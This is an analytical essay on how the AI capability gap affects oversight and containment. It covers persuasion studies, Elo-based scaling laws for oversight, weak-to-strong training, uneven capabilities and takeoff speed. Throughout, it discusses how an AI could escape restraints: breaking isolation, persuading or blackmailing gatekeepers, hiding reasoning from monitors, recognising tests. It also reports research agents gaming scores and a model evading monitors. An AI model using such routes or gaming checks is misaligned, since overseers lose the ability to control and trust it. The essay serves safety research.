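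Hackenburg and colleagues eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters by making it write about as much as a debater, and as slowly. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. The limits cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Its advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from how much information it could deliver, which depends largely on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor had considered speed irrelevant in most areas.

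Overseers could apply the same limits to any AI they have to talk to, with few drawbacks. An AI under these limits could still do harm, because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as coached elite debaters, and a future system might choose its few words better.

When the researchers contacted people from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests that overseers could also require a waiting period before any release, and have the gatekeeper confirm the decision without speaking to the AI again. The experiments don't show how long the wait would have to be, because the researchers didn't measure opinions in the first few weeks, when a gatekeeper would be most likely to act.

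## How oversight weakens as the gap grows

The persuasion experiments each compared an AI with one group of people, so they show which side did better but not how the AI's odds of success change as the gap grows. That matters because overseers would have time to stop or to strengthen the restraints if each new system got past them slightly more often than the last. If restraints instead held perfectly up to some gap and then failed completely, the first warning might be an escape.

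*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the odds of successful oversight change as the capability gap grows. Scalable oversight means methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems. In the study, 15 language models played four games against each other, taking turns on each side. In each game, one side played the overseer and the other played an AI that the overseer had to catch, judge or contain.

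### Elo ratings

The researchers scored the players with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. An Elo rating is a score for skill in contests, and the difference between two players' scores gives the chance that each wins. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the AI's is *H*, the overseer's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as the AI succeeds half the time. The overseer's success rate falls to 9.1% if the AI is 400 points ahead, and to about 1% if it is 800 points ahead.

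Under this formula, oversight weakens gradually. The AI has to gain about 1,020 points to lower the overseer's chance of winning from 95% to 5%. But a 95% chance already requires the overseer to be about 510 points better at the game than the AI, so anyone who needs that much reliability loses it well before the AI catches up.

Stricter standards require the overseer to have a much bigger lead. Engels and colleagues point out that American nuclear reactors have to keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. An overseer that failed only once in 10,000 games would need a lead of about 1,600 points. If the AI then cut that lead in half, the overseer would still win 99% of its games, so a short series of tests would probably show no change, even though failures would be about a hundred times as common. A gradual decline therefore gives less warning than one might expect, because the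 dangerous part happens while the overseer still passes nearly every test.

### Flat, rising and flat again

These ratings measure skill at a particular game, whereas most of the debate about restraints concerns general ability. To connect the two, the researchers also gave each model a general rating, taken from a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They proposed that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum level of general ability, a player can't really play, so its skill stays flat. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line. Once the player has learned everything that helps, its skill levels off.

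The test used a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting upwards, saying one to four numbers each time, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying only "one" and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. All three stages appeared in the results. Among the strongest models, extra ability made no difference, and the rules gave the first player a lasting advantage.

An AI below a minimum level of capability stays behind a restraint because it can't mount a serious attack. Its good record is therefore poor evidence about the next system, which may be just capable enough for its attacks to start improving. Overseers can also fall below the minimum level for their task, and making them slightly more capable won't help until they reach it.

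People who believe in diminishing returns hope for the upper flat stretch, where an AI gains nothing from further intelligence, as in noughts and crosses. But if the overseer levels off while the AI is still improving, a more intelligent overseer won't help, and people would have to change the restraint itself.

A steeper rising stretch also makes a failure look more sudden. Suppose an AI gains four points of skill at the game for every point of general ability, while its overseer stays the same and starts with a 95% chance of winning. After the AI gains 100 points of general ability, the overseer's chance is about 66%. After another 100 points, it is about 16%. The formula is smooth, but developers who improve their systems by 200 points at a time would go from a fairly reliable restraint to a nearly useless one in a single release.

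### The four games

In the game Mafia, villagers act as the overseers and try to identify a killer hidden among them. The killer removes one villager each night, and the surviving players vote to remove a suspect each day. Both sides played better as their general ability rose, but the villagers improved faster, which is encouraging for oversight.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer judges which is right. More capable judges did better, but greater capability hardly made debaters more persuasive.

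Wargames is a role-play about a fictional company close to building AGI. One model plays the company's AI, which tries to escape, and another plays the monitor that tries to contain it. In each of five rounds, each player submits five actions. A third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, describes what happens and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. Models with greater general ability were steadily better monitors. The paper describes skill at escaping as mostly constant, though the researchers' online summary describes a slow improvement.

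The flat results in Debate and Wargames offer limited reassurance because they cover a narrow range of ability and could fall on either of the model's two flat stretches. The debaters may have already reached the limit of persuasion, so that stronger ones would do no better, or none of them may have been good enough for debating skill to start rising. The persuasion experiments make the first explanation look less likely, though those listeners heard only one side.

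Backdoor Code gave the most worrying result. In this game, a model adds a hidden fault to a short program that still passes its existing tests, and the overseer has to decide whether the program contains a backdoor. The overseers started with a large advantage, and even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers. But attackers improved much more with general ability than overseers did, so the researchers warned that a future model might be better at attacking than at overseeing.

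With slopes like these, the size of the gap isn't enough to predict the result, and overseers who keep pace with their AI systems in general ability could still lose control of them. Suppose an overseer gains one point of skill at the game for each point of general ability and an AI gains two, and that the overseer is 600 points better at the game when both have a general rating of 1,000. Against an AI rated 1,200, an overseer rated 1,000 is 200 points better at the game and succeeds 76% of the time. If both then improve by 400 points of general ability, the gap in general ability is still 200, but the AI is now 200 points better at the game, and the overseer succeeds only 24% of the time.

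The attackers' advantage may not keep growing in this way. More capable attackers won more often because they more often produced a fault that worked at all, not because they hid their faults better. Once a model can produce a working fault nearly every time, it would have to get better at hiding faults to gain any more.

### A chain of overseers

A large gap might be easier to manage in small steps. People could use a trusted AI to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next, and so on up to the system they want to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It works only if every step succeeds, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

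Let *g* be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final AI, and *t* the gap in their skill at the game. If both sides gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, and the chain has *n* equal steps, its chance of success is

P(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((t − g + g/n) / 400))^n

The term *t* − *g* is the advantage an AI would have over an overseer of the same general ability. The term *g*/*n* is the extra advantage the AI gets from being one step ahead.

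Suppose the AI is 400 points ahead of its overseer in both general ability and skill at the game, so an overseer and an AI of equal general ability would be evenly matched. With a single step, the overseer succeeds 9.1% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps leaves the AI only 200 points ahead at each, so each step succeeds 24% of the time, but the chance that both succeed is lower than with a single step, at 5.8%.

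If the general gap is still 400 but the first overseer is as good at the game as the final AI, a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points better at the game than the AI it watches and succeeds 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. Splitting the gap helps here because the game favours overseers. But a third step would lower the chain's success rate to 55.7%, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

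The two arrangements do equally well when the gap in skill is about 226 points, which means an overseer beats an AI of equal general ability about 73% of the time. So for a general gap of 400, a two-step chain is worth building only if the game favours overseers at least that much. For the chain to succeed 95% of the time, the overseer would have to beat an equally capable AI more than 99% of the time.

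A chain can also help with a much larger gap. If overseers have the same advantage as in the 57.7% example and the general gap is 1,200, a single step succeeds about 1% of the time, while the best chain, which has six steps, succeeds about 19% of the time. This success rate is much higher, but still too low to rely on.

The model gives success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game. These figures are from the abstract of the paper's latest version. The body still has 51.4% for Debate and 9.8% for Wargames, probably from an earlier calculation. The rates fall further as the gap grows and, according to the online summary, are close to zero beyond about 1,000 points.

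Even the figure for Debate is low, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of all single debates. None of these rates is high enough for a restraint to be reliable, so if they are accurate, the failure threshold for all four games is well below 400 points.

### How far to trust the figures

The general ratings come from people's votes on chatbot answers. Voters may prefer an answer because it is friendly or well laid out, so the ratings are a rough measure of intelligence and an even rougher measure of the ability to escape.

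The 400-point gap appears to be larger than any the researchers tested. The online summary lists general ratings for 14 of the 15 models, ranging from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points. The success rates at 400 therefore depend on extending the fitted lines, and the researchers assumed that neither side's skill would level off. All the models are far below superintelligence, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The experiment is much better evidence about the direction of each trend than about the chance of success at a gap of 400, let alone 1,000.

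The games are simple. In Wargames, a player only has to write a plan that convinces the narrator, not carry it out. The researchers told the models to be deceptive but didn't train them to be, so a system trained to deceive might do better. In Debate, they assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other, but capable systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

The chain calculation is also weak because the researchers tested only one step at a time. Multiplying the chances assumes that steps fail independently. In a real chain, a flaw that one overseer missed might carry over to the next system and make it a worse overseer, but a later check might also catch an earlier mistake. The calculation also assumes that if an AI loses a game to its overseer, people can trust it to oversee the next AI, which is a much stronger claim than that the overseer won.

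### Judges weaker than the debaters

A later study of debate, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), varied the gap by using judges of different sizes to assess answers to programming problems. It compared a full debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from the AI that proposed the answer but not from a critic. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding a critic raised accuracy by 0.140 for a judge smaller than the debaters, but by only 0.033 for a judge of the same size.

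Debate can make up for some of a judge's weakness, and it helps most when the critic is much better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The benefit shrank with the stronger judge because that judge was already more accurate without a critic, so the result doesn't mean that oversight gets better as the gap grows.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found something similar when using a judge's verdicts to train another model. When the judge was deliberately weakened, letting a second debater respond helped, and letting the first debater then reply helped more. With that extra reply, the trained model was nearly as accurate as one trained with a normal judge and a shorter debate. In early tests, the extra reply didn't help a normal judge.

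The results also suggested that how fast a judge deteriorated during training might matter more than how accurate it was. An overseer's verdicts can get worse as the AI learns from them, even if nobody replaces the AI with a stronger model, so an overseer that passes a test before training may need testing again during it.

Both experiments used AI judges, as did Engels and colleagues. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared people with weaker AI models as judges of the same debater. Only the people corrected their judgements through debate. If this holds more widely, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how well people would do across a similar gap. But people's advantage in debate may not carry over to other kinds of oversight, such as reading millions of lines of code.

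### Training strong models with weak ones

Older research tests whether a weak supervisor can train a strong model without reducing the model's performance to the supervisor's level. These experiments measure how much useful guidance a strong model can get from a weaker supervisor, which matters if people want to turn a strong model into a helper they can trust. They don't test whether a restraint would hold, because the strong model doesn't resist.

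In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on correct answers and had them label new examples. They then trained larger models on those labels, mistakes included, and compared the results with those of the same large models trained on correct answers. The largest model's original training took about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest's.

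The researchers measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered. If the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 90% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the supervisor's answers, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half when its supervisor was roughly as capable as the much older GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers encouraged it to be more confident in its own predictions, even where its supervisor disagreed.

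The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what an overseer does. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further improvements. They also gave two reasons why their test might be too easy. Their models had already seen a lot of human-level work in their original training, which may have made those abilities easier to draw out than superhuman ones would be. A superhuman model may also be better at imitating its supervisors' mistakes, because it will know a lot about how people behave.

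Later findings on the effect of the gap are mixed. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a strong model improved more when its supervisor was closer to it in size. But larger strong models also made better use of weak guidance, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave a theoretical reason why a larger strong model might help. A bigger gap can therefore make the supervisor's guidance worse while making the strong model better at overcoming errors in that guidance.

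The amount of training data also matters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments in which adding more examples labelled by the weak model eventually wiped out the strong model's gains, even across a large gap. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied a simplified mathematical model of the problem. When data were scarce, a threshold in the amount of data determined whether the strong model beat the weak one or failed. Weak supervision could therefore stop working at a fairly definite point even if the gap hadn't changed, though it is unclear how well this simplified case describes large language models.

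*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

That doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved. The stronger model was only about eight times the size of its teacher. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but 47% on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Some of the AI systems doing the research also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem, and Anthropic's staff disqualified those entries. The staff could score the methods only because they had the correct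 answers. People overseeing a superhuman system often wouldn't have them, so they would find it much harder to tell whether a method had worked or the system had gamed the test.

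## Whether there is one threshold or many

Real AI systems are far better than their overseers at some tasks and much worse at others, and a given restraint may depend on only one or two of those tasks. The task can evidently matter as much as the size of the gap, since Anthropic's best training method worked much better in mathematics than in coding. Yet most of the debate places AI systems on a single scale, with "slightly superhuman" as one point on it.

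### Yudkowsky's separate thresholds

Yudkowsky thought there was more than one threshold. In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, he listed many abilities that could each make an AI powerful enough to need special precautions. He gave no neat definition of an "advanced" AI because he thought a system could become one in several ways.

Some of Yudkowsky's thresholds are absolute, meaning they don't depend on how capable people are. One is "big-picture strategic awareness", which includes an AI knowing that it runs on a computer and will stop if someone turns the computer off. Another is the ability to plan backwards from a goal through several fields. He thought that once an AI has both, developers should start worrying about it resisting its off-switch. Other absolute thresholds include modelling other minds, programming, self-improvement and mastery of some decisive technology, such as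 factories that copy themselves.

His other thresholds are relative to people. An AI might understand human psychology well enough to manipulate its operators, have options that people can't foresee, or gain abilities faster than people can respond to them.

The difference matters for anyone who hopes to narrow the gap by improving the overseers. Better tools could help people keep up with a persuasive AI, but they don't affect whether it knows it has an off-switch. The improvement counter that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 would also fail at an absolute threshold.

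A system could also cross these thresholds in different orders. Yudkowsky thought an AI might roughly grasp that its programmers have power over it before it understood anything about internet security. It would then have a reason to escape but no means. A system that was brilliant at breaking into computers but unaware of its programmers' power would have no reason to use that skill to escape.

One commenter on the article complained that Yudkowsky switched between discussing extremely powerful agents and discussing systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter doubted most of Yudkowsky's guesses about which abilities would come first, and wanted controls that work for many combinations of abilities. That seems sensible, since nobody has shown they can predict the order.

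Yudkowsky also held that the same system can be uncontainable in one domain and containable in another. Arbital gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over.

In his view, a domain is hard to contain when more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. That doesn't happen in noughts and crosses, or with a problem whose one good solution is impossible to find, since a more intelligent system gets no closer to it. A box would therefore be safest if it left the AI only problems of these kinds.

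But such problems are still part of a richer world, as Yudkowsky warned. In Arbital's example, a noughts-and-crosses player that got onto the internet could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Even without the internet, it might bribe or distract a human opponent. So whether a system can be contained when it plays a game depends partly on abilities unrelated to the game.

### The abilities that restraints depend on

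Four abilities matter for most restraints. A system that is good at computer security is harder to isolate with software, and a persuasive one is harder for a human gatekeeper to contain. Monitoring works less well on a system that can hide its intentions, and honey pots and other tests work less well on one that recognizes them. Skill at chemistry has much less effect on any of these restraints.

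If any one of the four abilities could get the system out, the relevant gap is the largest of the four, and an average over all tasks can be very misleading. Suppose, with invented scores, that the overseers score 100 at everything and their restraints hold as long as the AI is no more than 25 points ahead at any of the four. The two systems below both average 120.

| Ability | System A | System B |
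|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 90 | 160 |
| Persuasion | 85 | 100 |
| Hiding intentions | 90 | 105 |
| Noticing tests | 95 | 115 |
| Mathematics | 170 | 120 |
| Chemistry | 160 | 120 |
| Protein design | 150 | 120 |
| Engineering | 120 | 120 |
| Average | 120 | 120 |

Systems A and B are both slightly superhuman on average, so someone who knew only their averages would give them the same restraints. System A's overseers can restrain it, even though it is up to 70 points ahead of them at useful work, because it is behind them at all four of the abilities that matter for escape. But System B is 60 points ahead of its overseers at computer security, so they can't restrain it.

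Overseers may still be able to hold System B if they can make every way out depend on something it is bad at. They could disconnect its computer from all networks and let only one person reconnect it. Breaking the software would no longer be enough, because System B would also have to persuade that person, and it is no more persuasive than its overseers. For each way out, the overseers should look at the AI's smallest lead among the abilities it needs. The gap that matters is then the largest of these figures across all the ways out:

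G = max over ways out *r* of (min over abilities *a* needed for *r* of *g*ₐ)

Here *g*ₐ is the AI's lead at ability *a*. Disconnecting the computer reduces System B's *G* from 60 to 15, which is its lead at noticing tests. The restraints can tolerate up to 25 points.

The formula is only a rough guide, since a big lead at one ability can partly make up for a small one at another. For example, System B might search the computer's files for something it could use to blackmail the gatekeeper. The formula also covers only the ways out that the overseers have thought of. But it explains how two layers of restraint can hold a system that would easily defeat one of them.

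### How uneven the systems of 2026 are

In at least one respect, the leading systems of 2026 look more like System B. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them by having them attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, AISI estimates. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

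AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be chance, though results on the second range also suggest a real improvement. The completion rate can rise without a large gain in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a system with a 96.3% chance of success at each step would finish 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish 60% of the time. A restraint that requires a long chain of successes can therefore weaken quickly as a system makes slightly fewer mistakes.

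The ranges are easier than many real targets. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. So the results are good evidence of the model's skill at computer security, but very little evidence of whether it could use that skill undetected, as it would have to in order to escape from a well-monitored box.

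OpenAI's tests included better-protected targets. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to receive that rating. A model qualifies if it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

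OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same model lower ratings in other fields. It is "High", one level below Critical, in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines these levels separately for each field, so they don't measure how far the model is ahead of people. But OpenAI also chooses its safeguards field by field, so in practice it uses several thresholds.

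Even a rating for one field can hide a lot of variation. Astra scored 56% on a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with about 31% for a strong expert. On a set about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored 41%, compared with the expert's 54%.

OpenAI also tested how well Astra could hide what it was doing. When told to avoid detection, it was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors. But it couldn't hide its work on hard problems that required long written reasoning. OpenAI warns that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what behavioural tests can show. So Astra has some ability in at least three of the four areas that matter for restraints, but its ability to hide its actions and notice tests is much harder to compare with its overseers' than its computer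 security skills are.

### What systems do half the time and what they do reliably

A system's most impressive results may also be ones it can't repeat reliably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, one set of estimates gives a 50% horizon of 19 minutes and an 80% horizon of 3 minutes.

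If the chance of success follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer, o1-preview would succeed 95% of the time only at tasks of about 23 seconds, but 20% of the time at tasks of about two hours. Which figure matters to overseers depends on what happens when the system fails. If nobody notices a failed escape, the system can try again, and ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If the overseers shut it down after the first failure, its chance stays at 20%. An alarm that detects failed attempts can therefore reduce the risk more than making each attempt slightly harder.

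The gap between the two horizons may be growing. A commenter on the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* noticed that they had begun to diverge after moving in lockstep. Ordinary work may also be harder for these systems than benchmarks suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found in OpenAI's data on its own research work that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

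This is weak reassurance about restraints, because a system that is unreliable at most work may be very reliable at one dangerous skill. Of AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks, the six longest would each take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish its reliability, and AISI had few human completion times for comparison, but the tasks were too easy to show where its reliability falls. METR's time horizons can't settle the matter for other dangerous skills either. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that the original tasks all involved software or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task.

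METR added more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't find any of the evaluations that models had designed for them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

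One explanation is that developers can easily train systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. These include many computer security problems, since a program can check whether an attack on a test machine worked. It is harder to train a system to choose good research directions, because a computer can't check the choice in the same way. This unevenness is bad for anyone who wants a restrained system to do safety research, because a skill that helps it escape may improve faster than the judgement that would make it useful. However, an escape might also require judgement, for example about how the overseers will respond to something they have never seen.

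### Making a system weak where it matters

Unevenness could also help overseers if they could choose what a system is bad at. They would want something like System A, which is very good at science but no threat to its restraints. Eric Drexler, whose faith in confinement Vinge had rejected in 1993, proposed a way to get capable AI without one all-purpose agent. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute described "comprehensive AI services", a collection of narrow and broad AI products that could together reach a superintelligent level. One of these services would be to develop new ones, so progress wouldn't require a general agent.

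A service that designs proteins doesn't need to be persuasive, so its developers could leave that skill out. But a collection of services could have a dangerous combination of skills that no single service has. If one service finds flaws in software and another writes convincing messages, the overseers have to worry about anything that can direct both. Drexler also wanted the services to have strong models of what people approve and disapprove of. A system that can predict this accurately already has much of the information it would need to manipulate people.

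In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that can't model minds in more detail than its developers allow. It could still be extremely good at understanding materials and technology, but it would be less able to manipulate its programmers and perhaps to improve itself. He thought this was one of the few known restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it useless. However, the AI couldn't study human values or its own thinking in any depth, which would rule out several obvious ways of using it to help with alignment.

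A restriction on modelling people would also be hard to enforce, because human behaviour affects so much of the world that an AI could end up modelling people while studying something else. Yudkowsky imagined people having to approve each new subject that involves human minds, with an AI requesting approval every second. If each request took a minute to check, 60 people would have to be checking requests at all times. One commenter thought it would be "shocking" if developers accepted such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. The commenter also doubted that the restriction would help much, since a system that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably has a deeper problem.

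There is some evidence that developers would struggle to leave out computer security skills in particular. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks increasingly appears as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. Finding a flaw in order to repair it is also much of the work of exploiting it. A developer who wanted a system that programs well but can't attack computers might therefore have to accept one that programs less well.

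OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and gives only selected users access to its most advanced abilities in this field, but it hasn't removed the skill. In tests where people tried to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Refusals and restricted access can protect against human misuse, but they don't make the model less able to attack its own restraints. Whether it would use the skill that way depends on its goals and on OpenAI's monitoring. Yudkowsky's list includes a similar danger, that a limited AI could suddenly become much more capable if its limits break or someone removes them.

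Overseers may find it easier to limit how a system can use a skill, as when the persuasion researchers made their AI write less and more slowly. Similarly, disconnecting a computer leaves a skilled attacker less to attack. But these measures also limit the useful work a system can do, especially when that work needs the same access as an escape.

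## How much time takeoff speed leaves for restraints

Restraints mostly give researchers time for other work, such as learning how to set a system's goals. Their value therefore depends on how long the newest systems remain capable enough to be useful but not so far beyond their overseers that every restraint fails. People who agree on both limits can still disagree about whether to rely on restraints if they expect systems to pass through this range at different speeds. Over five years, researchers would get a great deal of help from systems they can restrain. If the passage takes five weeks, a developer may not finish testing the first useful system before someone builds one that nobody can restrain.

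### From a range to a length of time

The time available equals the width of the range divided by the rate of growth:

T = W / r

METR's task lengths are a convenient scale for capability. Suppose a system becomes useful when it can do tasks that take a person 40 hours, a working week, and restraints stop holding it when it can do tasks that take 2,000 hours, about a working year. The second length is 50 times the first, or about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50).

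METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, systems would cross the range in a little over 16 months. They would take about 23 months at four months per doubling, which is close to what AISI estimated in May for METR's 80% horizon. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, they would take about 40 months.

Disagreements about how fast AI capabilities grow can matter more than disagreements about the task length at which restraints fail. Someone who thinks restraints fail at 500-hour tasks, but expects task length to double every seven months, has about 26 months. Someone who trusts restraints up to 2,000 hours, but expects a doubling every 89 days, has about nine months less. Raising the failure threshold from 2,000 hours to 4,000 adds only the time of one doubling.

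Task length is only a stand-in for the capability gap. It doesn't measure persuasion or the ability to hide intentions, and it leaves out any improvement in the overseers. Nobody has shown that restraints fail at 2,000 hours or at any other task length, so the calculation is more useful for comparing rates than for predicting when restraints will fail.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and self-improvement

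Hanson and Yudkowsky argued online in late 2008 about how fast AI takeoff would be, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another. It plans to keep its improvements to itself until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating an industry. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large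 community of builders and users.

If he was right, a system's overseers would belong to the community whose tools are improving, so the gap might widen slowly even if AI progressed quickly.

Yudkowsky thought the important difference between projects was how directly their results feed back into their own abilities. A better computer mouse makes a programmer slightly more productive, whereas an AI that improves its own reasoning can use that better reasoning to make the next improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team, which invented the mouse, didn't.

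In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky expected such self-improvement to take hold at, or probably well before, the level of a "minimally transhuman mind" that could write its own textbooks on AI theory. On this view, growth speeds up enormously at about the point where a system becomes really useful, so systems would leave the usable range almost as soon as they entered it.

But he thought his core argument would survive a rise that took two years instead of a week. He called everything between a week and a century "a narrow window" because he was counting the steps a processor can perform one after another, about 10¹⁵ in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. For overseers, the difference between a week and a century is enormous. A two-year rise would give them about as long as the four-month doubling time does in the example above.

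Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after a year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". Such secrecy wouldn't stop the AI's own overseers, who work inside the project, from using the whole two years if they recognised what was happening.

### Bostrom's model and Christiano's reply

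Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the dispute a formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* rises equals the optimisation power *O*, meaning the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by its recalcitrance *R*, meaning how hard it is to improve:

dI/dt = O / R

At first, people supply nearly all the effort to improve the system. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Beyond it, optimization power (*O*) rises with the system's intelligence (*I*). If the two rise in proportion and recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve) stays the same, every doubling of intelligence takes equally long. If recalcitrance rises in proportion too, intelligence grows linearly, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

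In the most alarming case, improvement gets easier as the system becomes more intelligent. Suppose recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes four months, all the later ones together take less than another four. If capability measured by task length grew like this, systems would cross the illustrative range in just under eight months instead of 23. Bostrom thought a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive.

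Christiano argued for a more gradual start in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at AI research, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse, and people will already be using it to speed up their work. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

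A four-year doubling is slow only by comparison, since it means growth of about 19% a year. The definition may also be a poor guide for overseers, because a company could keep its best systems for its own research and take them through the whole usable range before they had much effect on world output.

### What the measurements show

The length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But the confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 figure runs from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The figure for GPT-5, released six months earlier, was about 3 hours, so the Opus 4.6 result is compatible with a doubling time anywhere from about six weeks to about eight months. METR's estimate of an 89-day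 doubling time uses many models and is much steadier, but it can't show whether growth sped up in any particular few months.

After METR published its result for Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that the model was not far off trend on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

That index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice the earlier rate. Its figures to September 2026 show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Publicly released models therefore show one clear acceleration, in 2024, followed by roughly steady growth.

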